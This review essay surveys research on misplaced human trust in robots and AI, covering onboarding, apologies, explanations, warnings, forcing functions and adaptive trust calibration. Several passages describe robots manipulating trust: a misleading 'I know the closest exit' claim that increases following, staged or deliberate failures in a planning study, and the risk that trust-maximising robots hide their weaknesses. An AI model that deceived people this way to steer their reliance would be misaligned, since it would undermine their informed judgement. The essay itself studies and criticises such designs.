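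Practice can raise trust before any fault appears. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping* (2025), participants wore a robot that helped them grasp objects. Average trust rose from 69% to 86% after the first use, and every participant's score increased. When the robot then made errors, trust fell, although people recovered from most errors without dropping the object. If their first session had ended before the errors, they would have left with higher trust and no practice in correcting the robot.

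Experience can also have the opposite effect on trust. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (2025), trust fell after an error-free block and rose after a block with errors, which surprised the researchers. Participants may have gained confidence by getting used to the task, but either way a designer can't assume that a demonstrated error will lower trust.

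People may also fail to recognise which behaviour is a fault. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017) describes a small experiment in which people worked with a physical robot on a manufacturing task. Participants with a faulty robot did not rate it as significantly less trustworthy than participants with a working robot rated theirs. Five participants reported faults in a robot that had none. Demonstrations therefore need an explanation of what went wrong, and movements that look odd but are harmless need explaining too.

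### A proposal for structured first sessions

Pagliarani and colleagues propose "capability onboarding", a structured first session in which users experience a robot's limits before using it unsupervised. They argue that people now learn a machine's limits largely by chance, as when drivers of partly automated cars see the system fail during their first few trips.

Pagliarani and colleagues propose such sessions but report no experiment in which people took one. The evidence already described supports parts of the proposal. People do learn from failures they can recognise, and a session could include the explanations and corrections they miss when they learn alone. But the bad demonstration of the pet feeder lost most of its effect on trust within a week, and most people in the UC Merced evacuations followed a robot they had just seen take two wrong turns.

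What people learn in one session would also go out of date. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a robot's software may improve while its user still believes in the old limits, or that its hardware may wear out while uneventful use makes the user more confident. They consider over-trust after many routine handovers the most important case, and say that single-session experiments can't detect it. Their reasoning supports short refresher sessions, especially after a software update, though how often people would need them is unknown.

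Someone must also choose which failures users see. Muravyov and Cila, in *Designing with Fallibility* (2026), ask who gets to define what counts as a robot failure. A manufacturer might well prefer to demonstrate a dropped towel rather than a fall on the stairs. It would have less room to act on that preference if sessions used recorded failures, chosen by how much harm each could do and how often it happens.

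A good session would end with a test. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest asking people to estimate limits such as the robot's success rate or sensing range, and comparing their answers with measured values. Researchers should report overestimates and underestimates separately, because the two could cancel out in an average. They would then record how often the same people intervene or needlessly avoid the robot, since a person may give the right answer and still not act on it.

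The second part of the proposal is to replace the signals each maker now invents with a standard set showing what a robot can and can't do. People would learn the set once, as they learn traffic signals. Someone who knows that amber means "check my directions" on a hospital robot could then apply that to a different robot at an airport.

A standard would have to define how reliable a robot is when it gives each signal, as well as the signal's colour or sound. Makers would need to agree on these reliability levels and check them in similar conditions. If amber means that one robot is right 50% of the time and another 89%, someone who learned to turn away from the first would be wrong to turn away from the second. Someone who learned to trust a signal from an accurate robot could also over-trust the same signal from an inaccurate one.

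### New failures and people without training

Training on known failures is most likely to help with new ones that have the same cause. Someone who has seen that a robot can't lift a heavy cup can reasonably expect it to struggle with a heavy jug, but that won't help them predict that the robot will drop a light glass its camera can't see. This is a good reason to show people why a robot failed, as Kwon and colleagues tried to do. They hoped that understanding the cause would help people predict how the robot would do on other tasks, but they didn't test whether it did.

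People's usual way of predicting ability may mislead them about robots. A person who plays tennis can probably manage some badminton, because human skills often transfer. *The Development of Overtrust* points out that a robot may be unable to do something that looks easy to a person if its software has no response for it. In the Pong experiment, people had enough evidence to suspect a gap in the program's ability, but most didn't trust it much less.

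Researchers could test whether training carries over to new tasks by giving one group a practice session in which the robot fails in several ways, and another group a session of equal length in which it doesn't fail. Both groups would then work with the robot on new tasks, some of which it does well and some badly. A useful session would reduce reliance mainly on the tasks the robot does badly. If the trained group relied on the robot less for every task, they would have learned to distrust it in general. Testing people again after a month of routine success would show whether the effect had faded.

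Training could also teach users to expect less of a robot whenever a task or setting differs from those in which they have seen it work. *SAFE* found that the neural networks that now control many robots succeed much less often on tasks outside their training. Users who followed this rule would sometimes underestimate a robot, but they could find out what else it can do by trying it in a safe setting.

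Many people near a robot will never get to practice with it. A hospital can train its nurses, but visitors and new patients will also encounter the robot. *Warning* (2020) describes how people with little or no experience of robots form expectations from a robot's appearance and actions, and from sources such as films. These expectations may not match the robot's abilities. In an evacuation, almost everyone lacks relevant experience, because even a building's staff may never have followed its guide robot in a fire.

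Standard signals could eventually help bystanders, but only after enough of them had learned the signals elsewhere. People see traffic lights every day and can watch what others do at them, but they may see a robot's evacuation signal only once. Expressive movement has an advantage because participants in Kwon and colleagues' study understood it without training, although they were watching a video with nothing else to do.

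Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that a robot apply cautious safety limits for physical contact when it can't tell how vulnerable a person is. Designers could likewise assume that anyone the robot can't identify as trained has had no training. A guide robot would then point out the marked exit to a stranger before suggesting another route, and would call a trained member of staff when it was unsure of both routes.

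## Do warnings, explanations and apologies lower misplaced trust?

A guide robot can try to influence how much strangers trust it by warning them that it makes mistakes, explaining its directions, or apologising after a wrong turn. Many researchers have studied these methods as ways to raise trust, so a result they count as a success may make over-trust worse.

### Trust repair and trust dampening

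Trust repair is anything a robot does to restore trust after an error, and trust dampening is anything it does to lower trust that is too high. De Visser, Peeters and colleagues use both terms in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (2020), borrowing the idea from John Gottman's research on couples. Methods of repair include apologizing, promising to improve, blaming someone else and insisting that no error occurred, which they call gas-lighting. These all count as repair because they are meant to raise trust, whether or not what the robot says is true.

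Some researchers suggest that a robot can dampen people's trust by, for example, saying what it can't do, asking for help, or warning that it may do badly in the current conditions. They recommend doing this after a lucky guess as well as after a mistake that nobody noticed, because an undeserved success can also mislead people.

Whether an apology reduces harm depends on how reliable the robot is. Suppose someone's own exit is safe with probability 0.70. After watching the robot take a wrong turn, they estimate its reliability at 0.65 and decide not to follow it. The robot apologises, their estimate rises to 0.75, and they follow it after all. If the robot's true reliability is 0.85, the apology cuts their chance of harm from 30% to 15%. If its true reliability is 0.50, the apology raises that chance from 30% to 50%. The apology and the person's reaction are the same in both cases, so nobody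 can tell from the rise in trust whether the apology helped.

De Visser and colleagues make two predictions from theory, without an experiment to test them. First, a robot that lowers expectations before a task and then does it well may reduce trust over time, because it has downgraded itself unnecessarily. Second, people build up goodwill towards a robot over many pleasant interactions and then take its errors less seriously. If the second prediction is right, dampening trust will be hardest with the robots people have used longest and like most.

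### Explanations in a simulated evacuation

Explaining a direction might seem safer than apologising, since it gives people something to judge. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of explanations when a robot and a crowd point people in opposite directions.

Participants controlled a character in a virtual office from their own computers. A robot guided them to a meeting room, but went in a figure eight around cubicles on the way. In pilot tests, 64% of people rated this guidance as bad. Then an emergency began and a countdown appeared on the screen. A crowd of animated people ran to the left while the robot waited at the door and directed the participant to the right.

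The robot asked "Excuse me, would you like to follow me", and for three of the four groups it added a reason. The researchers compared these groups with people from their 2019 experiment, in which the same robot gave no message.

| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (2019 experiment) | 7 of 59 (12%) |
| Invitation only | 13 of 59 (22%) |
| "because I am a robot" | 15 of 60 (25%) |
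| "because I am an emergency robot" | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 26 of 59 (44%) |

When the robot gave no message, 78% of people went with the crowd. When it claimed to know the closest exit, people split almost evenly between the robot and the crowd. Significantly more people followed the robot with either this claim or the "emergency robot" message than when it was silent.

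There is much weaker evidence that empty reasons increase following. "Because I am a robot" gives people no reason to expect a safe exit. Nayyar and colleagues included it because a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues had found that people comply more with a request that only sounds as if it gives a reason. But it increased following hardly more than the plain invitation did, and neither message was significantly more effective than silence. Nayyar and colleagues state in their summary that even uninformative messages increase following, but in their conclusion they more cautiously leave this for future work.

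In a second experiment, the robot told some people that it knew where the emergency was, had learned all the exits and could use its camera to find an unblocked one. This much longer explanation was no more persuasive than the short claim about the closest exit (39% followed, compared with 42%), and it added about seven and a half seconds to the evacuation.

Both exits in this simulation were equally far away, so following the robot wasn't a mistake. The experiment shows that explanations increase following, but not how much harm they would do if the robot were wrong. Still, the most persuasive message was misleading, since the robot's exit was no closer than the crowd's. Participants couldn't check the claim, and it came from a robot that had just gone in circles looking for a meeting room. A robot with a faulty map could give the same explanation. Nayyar and colleagues warn that explanations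 may make people trust robots too much.

### When an explanation can protect people

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people seldom examine each explanation a machine gives, because doing so takes effort, and tend instead to take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the machine is competent. The usual case for transparency is that people who hear a machine's reasons can reject the bad ones, which requires them to examine the reasons each time.

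People are more likely to check an AI's answer when checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about protecting people from manipulative chatbots, summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) explains reliance as a choice in which people weigh drawbacks against benefits. A Microsoft review of about 50 papers (2024) also found that explanations designed to help people check answers helped reduce over-reliance on text-generating AI.

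More transparency protects people when it lets them check what the robot says, but may put them at greater risk when it doesn't. To check "I know the closest exit," a visitor would have to explore the building. A visitor can check "The exit is through that door, under the green sign" at a glance, so if the robot has misread the hallway and there is no green sign, the visitor can see the error. Once smoke hides the sign, however, checking is as hard as finding the way out alone, and the same explanation can still persuade the visitor but no longer helps them catch a mistake.

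### Apologies and what they restore

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, asked whether trust repair works better on people who believe that a robot can feel. In an online warehouse simulation, 400 people checked boxes that a robot brought them by comparing serial numbers. In four of the five groups, the robot brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth of ten turns. It then apologised, promised to do better, denied the mistake or kept quiet, depending on the group. In the fifth group, the robot made no errors.

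Before the task, participants rated how much they thought the robot could experience things such as emotions and pain. In the apology group, trust changed 0.44 points more favourably for each extra point on this rating. The figure was 0.32 for denials, 0.15 for silence and about zero for promises. Only the figure for apologies differed significantly from the figure for silence.

The robot picked the wrong box three times in ten whatever it said, so the extra trust didn't reflect better performance. People who heard "I'll do better next time" on the third box watched it fail again on the sixth. Trust might have fallen too low after the errors, in which case raising it would have been a correction. But the researchers measured trust with a short questionnaire and didn't compare it with the robot's 70% reliability, so they didn't show whether the higher trust was deserved.

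Esterwood and Robert point out that designers could make apologies more effective by encouraging people to see robots as conscious. They also recognise that this may be deceptive, and that an effective apology from a robot that can't improve could lead people to trust it when they shouldn't.

The most recent of these experiments, published as a preprint in December 2025, used a physical robot. Naderi and colleagues had 30 students work with a four-legged robot that delivered building blocks in one task and counted bricks in another. In each task, the robot succeeded once and showed a happy face. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The table gives average trust out of 100.

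| Task | After success | After failure | After apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering blocks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 |

After the apology, students regained 44% of their lost trust in the first task and 38% in the second. The study had no group without an apology, so some of this recovery may have come from the passing of time or from answering the same questions again. Students also rated their trust before the robot had performed any better, so they had no new evidence of its reliability.

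The individual questionnaire items are more reassuring. After the apology in the delivery task, scores for friendliness and communication returned to the high 70s, while those for competence and consistency reached only the low 60s. Students seem to have partly distinguished between a pleasant robot and a capable one. Their willingness to give it another job also depended on its record, falling from 90% after one failure to 63% after two. The overall trust score combines these qualities, so its 44% recovery probably overstates how much students' expectation of success recovered.

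*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* raises a more basic objection to studying repair this way. It argues that a robot can disappoint people but can't betray them, because it has no interests to pursue at their expense, so people may be relying on it more as they would on a tool. A person's regret is a sign that they may try harder, but a robot's apology is no evidence that its camera still works.

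An apology could give that information if it included the cause. "I'm sorry, I took a wrong turn because my camera can't see through smoke" gives people a reason to doubt the robot in smoke and to keep relying on it in clear hallways. Researchers could test whether a message leads people to trust a robot only when it deserves it by having two robots make the same error, repairing only one, and having each say truthfully whether it had been repaired. A good message would restore reliance on the repaired robot and leave reliance on the other one low. Just admitting mistakes seems unlikely to be enough, since most participants at UC Merced followed a robot that had admitted two wrong turns.

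### Warnings that a robot may be wrong

Printing "This robot can make mistakes" on a robot's side costs almost nothing, but the warning can't help people decide whether to trust the robot on their current trip, because it is equally true of every robot and every trip. A single overall reliability figure doesn't help with that decision either, since it is also the same on every trip.

A general warning can correct a person's estimate of how reliable the robot is on average, which matters if they thought it was never wrong. But if the robot does better on average than they would alone, they are still right to follow it. A warning strong enough to make people ignore the robot altogether would help only those who do better than it does, and an instruction not to use the robot would help them more.

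People also easily disregard such warnings. Participants in the image-identification experiment by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues knew that the robots could be wrong, yet most still changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them. The experiment had no unwarned group, so the warning may have had some effect, but participants still relied a great deal on random advice.

General warnings can still be useful where people can make a quick check. A visitor who remembers that robots make mistakes may look up at the exit sign before walking past it. Makers also have good reason to be honest about their products. But de Visser and colleagues worry about needlessly lowering trust, and general warnings are an extreme case of this. If a robot is right on 80 of 100 trips and warns people before every one, 80 of its warnings will be false alarms.

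A fixed warning is much more useful if it names a condition that people can see. Suppose 75 of the 100 trips are in clear air, where the robot is right 70 times, and 25 are in smoke, where it is right only 10 times. The warning "Don't follow me in smoke" lets people rely on the robot in clear air and choose their own route in smoke. If they find a safe exit on 15 of the smoky trips, they will be right 85 times in total, compared with 80 if they always followed the robot. The robot doesn't need to estimate its confidence on each trip, because people can see the smoke, but its maker does need to have tested it in smoke.

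### Forcing people to think first

Warnings and explanations leave people free to go along with the robot without thinking. A forcing function is a step that makes people think or act before the robot's advice can take effect. The idea came to AI from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists and pause to reconsider a diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing functions on 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and correctly identified the ingredient in 75% of the meals. The forcing functions made people choose for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and explanation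 immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure.

| | Explanation at once | Forcing function | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the wrong ingredient when the AI was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing people to think first reduced their over-reliance on the AI by a quarter when they chose which ingredient to replace. Over-reliance for the whole decision, including the choice of replacement, fell from 30% to 26%, which could easily be due to chance. On the meals the AI got wrong, people who had to think first still did much worse than people who had no AI.

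Forcing also did not improve overall results. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, the averages imply that success on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain on the others. This trade-off is worthwhile when accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice. It might suit a robot that hands out medicines, where a missed dose is often less dangerous than a double dose.

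The forcing designs reduced user approval less than people often suppose. Participants rated them as more complex, at 2.95 out of five compared with 2.64. On average, participants also trusted the system slightly less and were slightly less willing to use it often, but these differences were not significant. Participants who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong, as we would expect if they followed it more. Even mild dislike may matter to a company selling robots, though. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

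Forcing functions may also give the least help to people who don't enjoy hard thinking, who need it most. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by how much they enjoyed hard thinking. When the AI was wrong about a meal, forcing functions led both groups to choose the right ingredient more often, but only the group that enjoyed hard thinking made significantly more correct decisions overall on those meals.

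Later tests with screen-based AI have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-person experiment in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They worked particularly badly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had more success by asking a specific question. They gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and others did both or neither. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both questions may have been no better, or even worse.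 People thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a maker who relies on users' preferences could choose the less effective design.

A robot could use the same idea by stating what its plan depends on and asking about it: "I'm assuming the east stairs are open. Have you seen them today?" Forcing functions like this help when people have knowledge they would otherwise fail to use. An office worker, for example, might know that builders closed the stairs that morning. Someone who has never been in the building can only guess, even if the question makes them think harder.

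People also need time to think before the robot answers. In Nayyar and colleagues' simulation, people took about half a minute to evacuate, so the 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues used would have roughly doubled the evacuation time. Asking "Which way did you come in?" before pointing takes a few seconds and draws attention to an exit the person has already used. Better still, a guide robot could ask visitors to find the nearest exit when they arrive. When a home robot reminds someone about pills, the person usually has plenty of time to check the packet before the robot gives its answer.

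### Should a robot pretend to be worse than it is?

If people ignore warnings and dislike being made to think, a designer might consider having the robot make mistakes on purpose. *The Development of Overtrust* suggested programming harmless failures into machines for this reason. De Visser and colleagues define dampening broadly enough to allow this, although the methods they list all involve telling people about real limits.

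The argument for staged mistakes is that they can make people's beliefs about a robot more accurate. If someone thinks a robot is 95% reliable when it is 60% reliable, and watching it drop a towel lowers their estimate to 65%, their estimate is closer to the truth. Over-trusting the robot might harm them much more than a dropped towel does. A staged mistake could also remind people to check on a robot after a long run of successes.

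However, staged mistakes mislead people about the robot's real faults. Someone who sees it drop a towel still won't know that it can't see through smoke. The people being misled also haven't agreed to be manipulated. We might excuse this in an emergency, but a designer who plans it months in advance has time to tell them the truth.

Staging errors would also make real failures less informative. Suppose a robot makes 5 real errors and 15 staged ones in 100 trips. Anyone who discovers the policy will know that three in four errors are staged, and may well ignore a real one. To keep the policy secret, makers would have to mislead buyers about how often the robot fails.

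It also isn't clear that pretending to be incompetent would work. Researchers have tested staged incompetence for years. The robot that circled at Georgia Tech, the one that took wrong turns at UC Merced and the one that drew a figure eight for Nayyar and colleagues were all scripted, and many people followed them anyway. Far fewer people followed the robot in the emergency maze, though, after a staged failure to find the exit. But a guide robot that deliberately led visitors to the wrong exit would teach them a dangerous route.

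Makers could get most of the benefit without deceiving users. They could add deliberate errors to a first practice session, as long as they tell users in advance and point out each error afterwards. Users would then practise catching mistakes while knowing which ones the robot really makes. Outside training, a robot that detects signs that someone trusts it too much can describe a real limit relevant to what they are about to do.

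## Can a robot detect over-trust and respond to it?

In adaptive trust calibration, the robot estimates a person's trust during use and intervenes only when that trust doesn't match the robot's reliability. This is meant to be more selective than a printed warning, which reaches everyone, including people who already doubt the robot enough. It could also make the robot less tiring to work with, since *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* points out that continually monitoring information about a machine can add to people's workload.

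The software repeats five steps:

1. Estimate how reliable the robot is in the present situation.
2. Estimate how much the person trusts it.
3. Compare the two estimates.
4. If trust is too high by more than a set margin, intervene, for example by describing a limit. If trust is too low, give the person evidence that the robot can do the task.
5. Observe what the person does next, and update both estimates.

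Failure detectors give a rough answer to step 1, at least on familiar tasks. For step 2, the robot has to infer trust from what the person does, because no sensor can measure an attitude directly.

### Inferring trust from behaviour

A person who takes every turn a guide robot suggests without glancing at a sign probably trusts it more than someone who checks at each corner. Designers can record whether people accept advice, how often they check it, where they look and when they take over. *TIP* (2023) describes OPTIMo, a model by Xu and Dudek that infers trust from people's behaviour and the machine's record of successes and failures. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) similarly infers trust from people's decisions to take over and how well the robot handles each incident.

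Other researchers have tried to detect trust from bodily measurements. Guo and Yang (2020) review this work in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. One system classified people as trusting or distrusting from their brain activity and the electrical conductance of their skin. Another used eye tracking, including how long people's eyes rested on one spot and how far their gaze travelled.

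All of these signs have explanations other than over-trust. Someone who never checks the robot may trust it completely, be in a hurry, or not know where to look.

### A simple model of trust

Guo and Yang's own model needs no sensors. It describes a person's trust with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The predicted trust is the mean of the curve:

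trust = α / (α + β)

Each success that the person sees increases α, and each failure increases β.

Suppose a visitor starts with α = 1 and β = 1, as if they had seen a guide robot succeed once and fail once, so their trust is 0.50. Each later success adds 1 to α, and each later failure adds 1 to β. After nine successful trips through clear hallways, α is 10, β is still 1, and trust is 10/11, or about 0.91. Then smoke fills the hallway, and the robot's software estimates that its reliability has fallen to 0.60. Trust now exceeds estimated reliability by about 0.31. If the designers have set a threshold of 0.20, the robot gives a cue, such as "I often go wrong in smoke. Look for an exit sign."

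Without a cue, the visitor's trust would fall slowly. If the robot got 60% of its smoky trips right, the visitor would need to see about six of them before the gap shrank to 0.20.

Guo and Yang let successes and failures carry different weights for each person, and found that failures weighed more for most people. If a failure counts two and a half times as much as a success, trust in a robot that is right 90% of the time settles at about 0.78. If we read trust as an expected success rate, people who update this way end up trusting a robot too little when its reliability stays constant. In this model, over-trust is mainly a problem early on, or after conditions change and before failures accumulate.

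To test the model, Guo and Yang used records from 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones on a surveillance task and reported their trust after each of 100 trials. They trained the model on data from 38 participants and used it to predict the trust of the one left out, given that person's first ten reports and one in every ten after that. Its typical error was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. One of these was OPTIMo, but they had removed its information about people's behaviour, so the comparison doesn't show that such information is useless.

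The model assumes that the robot's reliability stays constant, but reliability changes when smoke appears. It also predicts the trust people report, which may differ from the success rate they expect. To calculate the gap between perceived and actual reliability, a designer would do better to predict perceived reliability, which the drone participants reported separately from trust.

Even if the robot accurately measures the gap between the visitor's trust and its own reliability, it can't tell from the gap alone whether the visitor should stop following, because that also depends on how safe the visitor's own exit is. Suppose the robot's reliability is still 0.60, the visitor's trust is 0.75 and their own exit is safe with probability 0.70. The visitor will follow the robot even though their own exit is safer, and the robot will stay silent because the gap is only 0.15.

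### The drone experiment

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, solve this problem by including the person's own ability in their definition. A person over-trusts a machine, on their account, when

*P*(trust) > the person's estimate of *P*(manual), although *P*(manual) > *P*(auto)

*P*(auto) is the machine's chance of doing the task correctly, *P*(manual) is the person's chance of doing it correctly by hand, and *P*(trust) is what the person believes *P*(auto) to be. Over-trust occurs when the person thinks the machine is better at the task than they are, but it is actually worse. Under-trust is the reverse.

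If a person hands a task over to the machine, Okamura and Yamada infer that the person expects the machine to do it better. The software therefore doesn't have to measure the person's beliefs, only determine which of the two is actually better at the task.

In an online test of the method, 194 people flew a simulated drone along a road with potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone inspect the road or looked at the image themselves. For the first six checkpoints, the weather was good and the drone was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began and its reliability dropped to 50%. A gauge on the screen showed the drone's reliability throughout. In the storm, people who inspected the images themselves were right about 86% of the time.

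The software detected over-trust when someone chose the drone in the storm and had also done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Four groups then each received a different kind of cue, and a fifth received none. The table gives averages for each group.

| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
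| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon eyes on the drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Only the written sentence led to significantly more manual inspection in the storm than no cue. People who saw it were also significantly better at telling potholes from clear road, as measured by sensitivity. The five groups did not differ significantly in the share of correct answers, but the rise from 60% to 72% is about what the change in behaviour should produce. Someone who inspects 63% of images by hand with 86% success, and leaves the rest to a drone that is right half the time, will be right about 73% of the time. The groups may have been too small to confirm the rise. Okamura and Yamada analysed only 116 people, with 18 to 29 in each group, because the other 78 flew off course and ran out of time.

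People without a cue barely changed their behaviour, despite the thunder, the poor visibility and the gauge. This conflicts with McGuirl and Sarter's finding that pilots made good use of a continuous display. Okamura and Yamada suggest that participants had too little time to learn how the gauge related to the drone's performance.

Participants also had a practical reason to keep using the drone. They had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints, and the researchers expected each one to take about 20 seconds with the drone and 25 by hand, including the flight. Anyone who used the drone in good weather and inspected every later checkpoint by hand would have needed about 520 seconds. The software may therefore have sometimes classified hurry as over-trust. Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that people use automation to save time and effort as well as to improve results, and propose adjusting the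 formula to allow for this.

A simpler design might have worked as well. The researchers controlled the weather, so the software always had data on when the drone was unreliable. It could have shown the sentence to everyone who chose the drone in the storm, without looking for a pattern in their earlier choices. The experiment did not test that rule, so it shows that a well-worded cue can change what people do, but not that detecting over-trust made the cue more effective. The Predictive Reliance Calibrator, a later method described in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, addresses part of this problem by predicting how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without a cue.

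### A chatbot that calculates a trust gap

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that runs all five steps. It computes one score for the person's trust, mostly from whether they accept each answer, and another for the system's trustworthiness. It then subtracts the second score from the first and responds if the gap exceeds a threshold. Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps.

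The system's score came from a hidden researcher's judgement, not from a measurement of its reliability. The researcher added flaws to some of the chatbot's answers and entered how serious they judged each one to be. The study therefore tested whether the parts of the loop run together, and Ding and colleagues say it can't establish whether the interventions work.

The records still show some practical difficulties. The estimate of the person's trust did not change after 16 of 25 flaws. When the software detected over-trust, it displayed a warning to verify the output because the system can make mistakes. This warning appeared alone 26 times, and the trust estimate stayed the same in 21 of those cases.

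The researcher corrected the system's answer six times during over-trust, and each correction narrowed the gap by raising the system's score. The person's estimated trust rose three of those times. Closing the gap this way is legitimate, since a better answer deserves more trust, but a guide robot can't always correct its answer on the spot. Explaining the answer without correcting it raised estimated trust in three of four cases and narrowed the gap in only one. The researcher chose when to intervene, often just after trust had dropped, so these counts can't show what caused the changes.

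Choosing a threshold was also difficult. Ding and colleagues set it lowest for legal tasks, at 0.06, so that the system would respond most readily where errors seemed most serious. Legal tasks still crossed their threshold least often, in 64% of steps compared with 82% for financial tasks, because the gaps were smaller. Overall, 103 of the 144 steps called for a response, and a robot that interrupted people that often would lose most of the advantage of being selective.

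### Planning with trust as a hidden variable

A robot can also respond to trust by changing the order of its actions. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) used a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for planning when something that affects the outcome is hidden from the robot, in this case the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The software keeps a probability for each trust level, updates these probabilities after every action, and looks for the plan with the highest total expected reward.

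In their task, a robot arm clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The researchers assigned these rewards:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

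Chen and colleagues showed 222 people videos of the arm online to learn how trust changes and how it affects people's choices. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell furthest when it had been high. People took over most often when the arm reached for the glass, but less often if they trusted the arm. A model that included trust predicted their choices slightly better than one that didn't, but it also had more adjustable parameters, which make it easier to fit the data.

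They then compared this planner with one that ignored trust, in an online experiment with 201 people and a laboratory experiment with 20. The planner that ignored trust began with the glass, where the reward was highest, and many people stopped it. The trust-aware planner moved the bottles first and the glass later. With the trust-aware planner, people took over the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in the laboratory, and the teams earned significantly more reward.

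The robot never failed in either experiment, so every takeover was unnecessary and any increase in trust was deserved. The results show that a robot can reduce under-trust by starting with easy tasks, but not that it can reduce over-trust.

For over-trust, Chen and colleagues used simulation. They assumed that the arm would drop the glass 90% of the time, and allowed the planner to fail on purpose. The arm first reaches for the can to test the simulated person's trust. If the person takes over, the software infers that trust is already low. If they let the arm continue, the software infers that trust is high, and the arm deliberately fails with the bottles before reaching for the glass. By then, the person is likely to take over.

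The planner fails on purpose because this earns more reward. If the person lets the arm try the glass, the expected reward is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, compared with 0 if they take over. The researchers had cut the reward for each bottle to 0.3 for this simulation, so failing with all three gives up 0.9. Failing is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to take over the glass. With the original reward of 1 per bottle, the threshold would be 38 points.

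Over 10,000 simulated runs, this planner averaged a reward of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust. The trust-maximising planner reached for the glass at the start, when people were most likely to take over before it could fail. Rewarding robots for high trust scores could therefore produce robots whose weaknesses stay hidden.

Maximising task reward doesn't rule out undeserved trust either. Suppose the arm drops the glass 20% of the time. Letting it try has an expected reward of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 9 = 0.6, so moving the bottles first to win the person's confidence raises the planner's expected reward. But success with a plastic bottle is weak evidence that the arm can handle a wine glass. If the glass is an heirloom whose loss the owner would put at −20, the expected reward for the owner is −1.6. They would be better off picking it up themselves, but the robot's success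 with the bottles would have persuaded them not to.

Chen and colleagues did not compare deliberate failure with telling people the truth, because their robot arm couldn't speak. A robot with a voice could say "I usually drop glasses" without losing reward or using the deception that makes staged mistakes objectionable.

### Wrong estimates and strangers

Errors in the trust estimate can make the robot miss over-trust or respond when it doesn't need to. With a threshold of 0.20, a robot that underestimates trust by 0.07 can miss a gap of 0.26, and one that overestimates it by 0.07 can give a cue at a gap of 0.14. In Guo and Yang's test, the typical error was 0.07 when people reported their trust every ten trials and 0.085 when they reported it every 25. Few people would put up with a home robot that kept asking them for these reports.

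Some errors come from how designers turn observations into a trust score. In Ding and colleagues' chatbot, expressing more concern about privacy raised a person's initial trust score because the researchers hadn't reversed the scale for those questions. They also point out that heart rate reflects stress but not necessarily trust. During a fire, almost everyone's heart rate would rise, whatever they thought of the robot.

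A model of trust can also behave in ways that real people might not. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) found that trust was highest in the scenario with an unreliable robot, although the team completed only 33% of its tasks. Real teams may behave this way too, or the result may come from the simulation's rules. Kalluri argues that recent models of trust, including some that robots could use for planning, have not been systematically checked against the combined results of earlier experiments.

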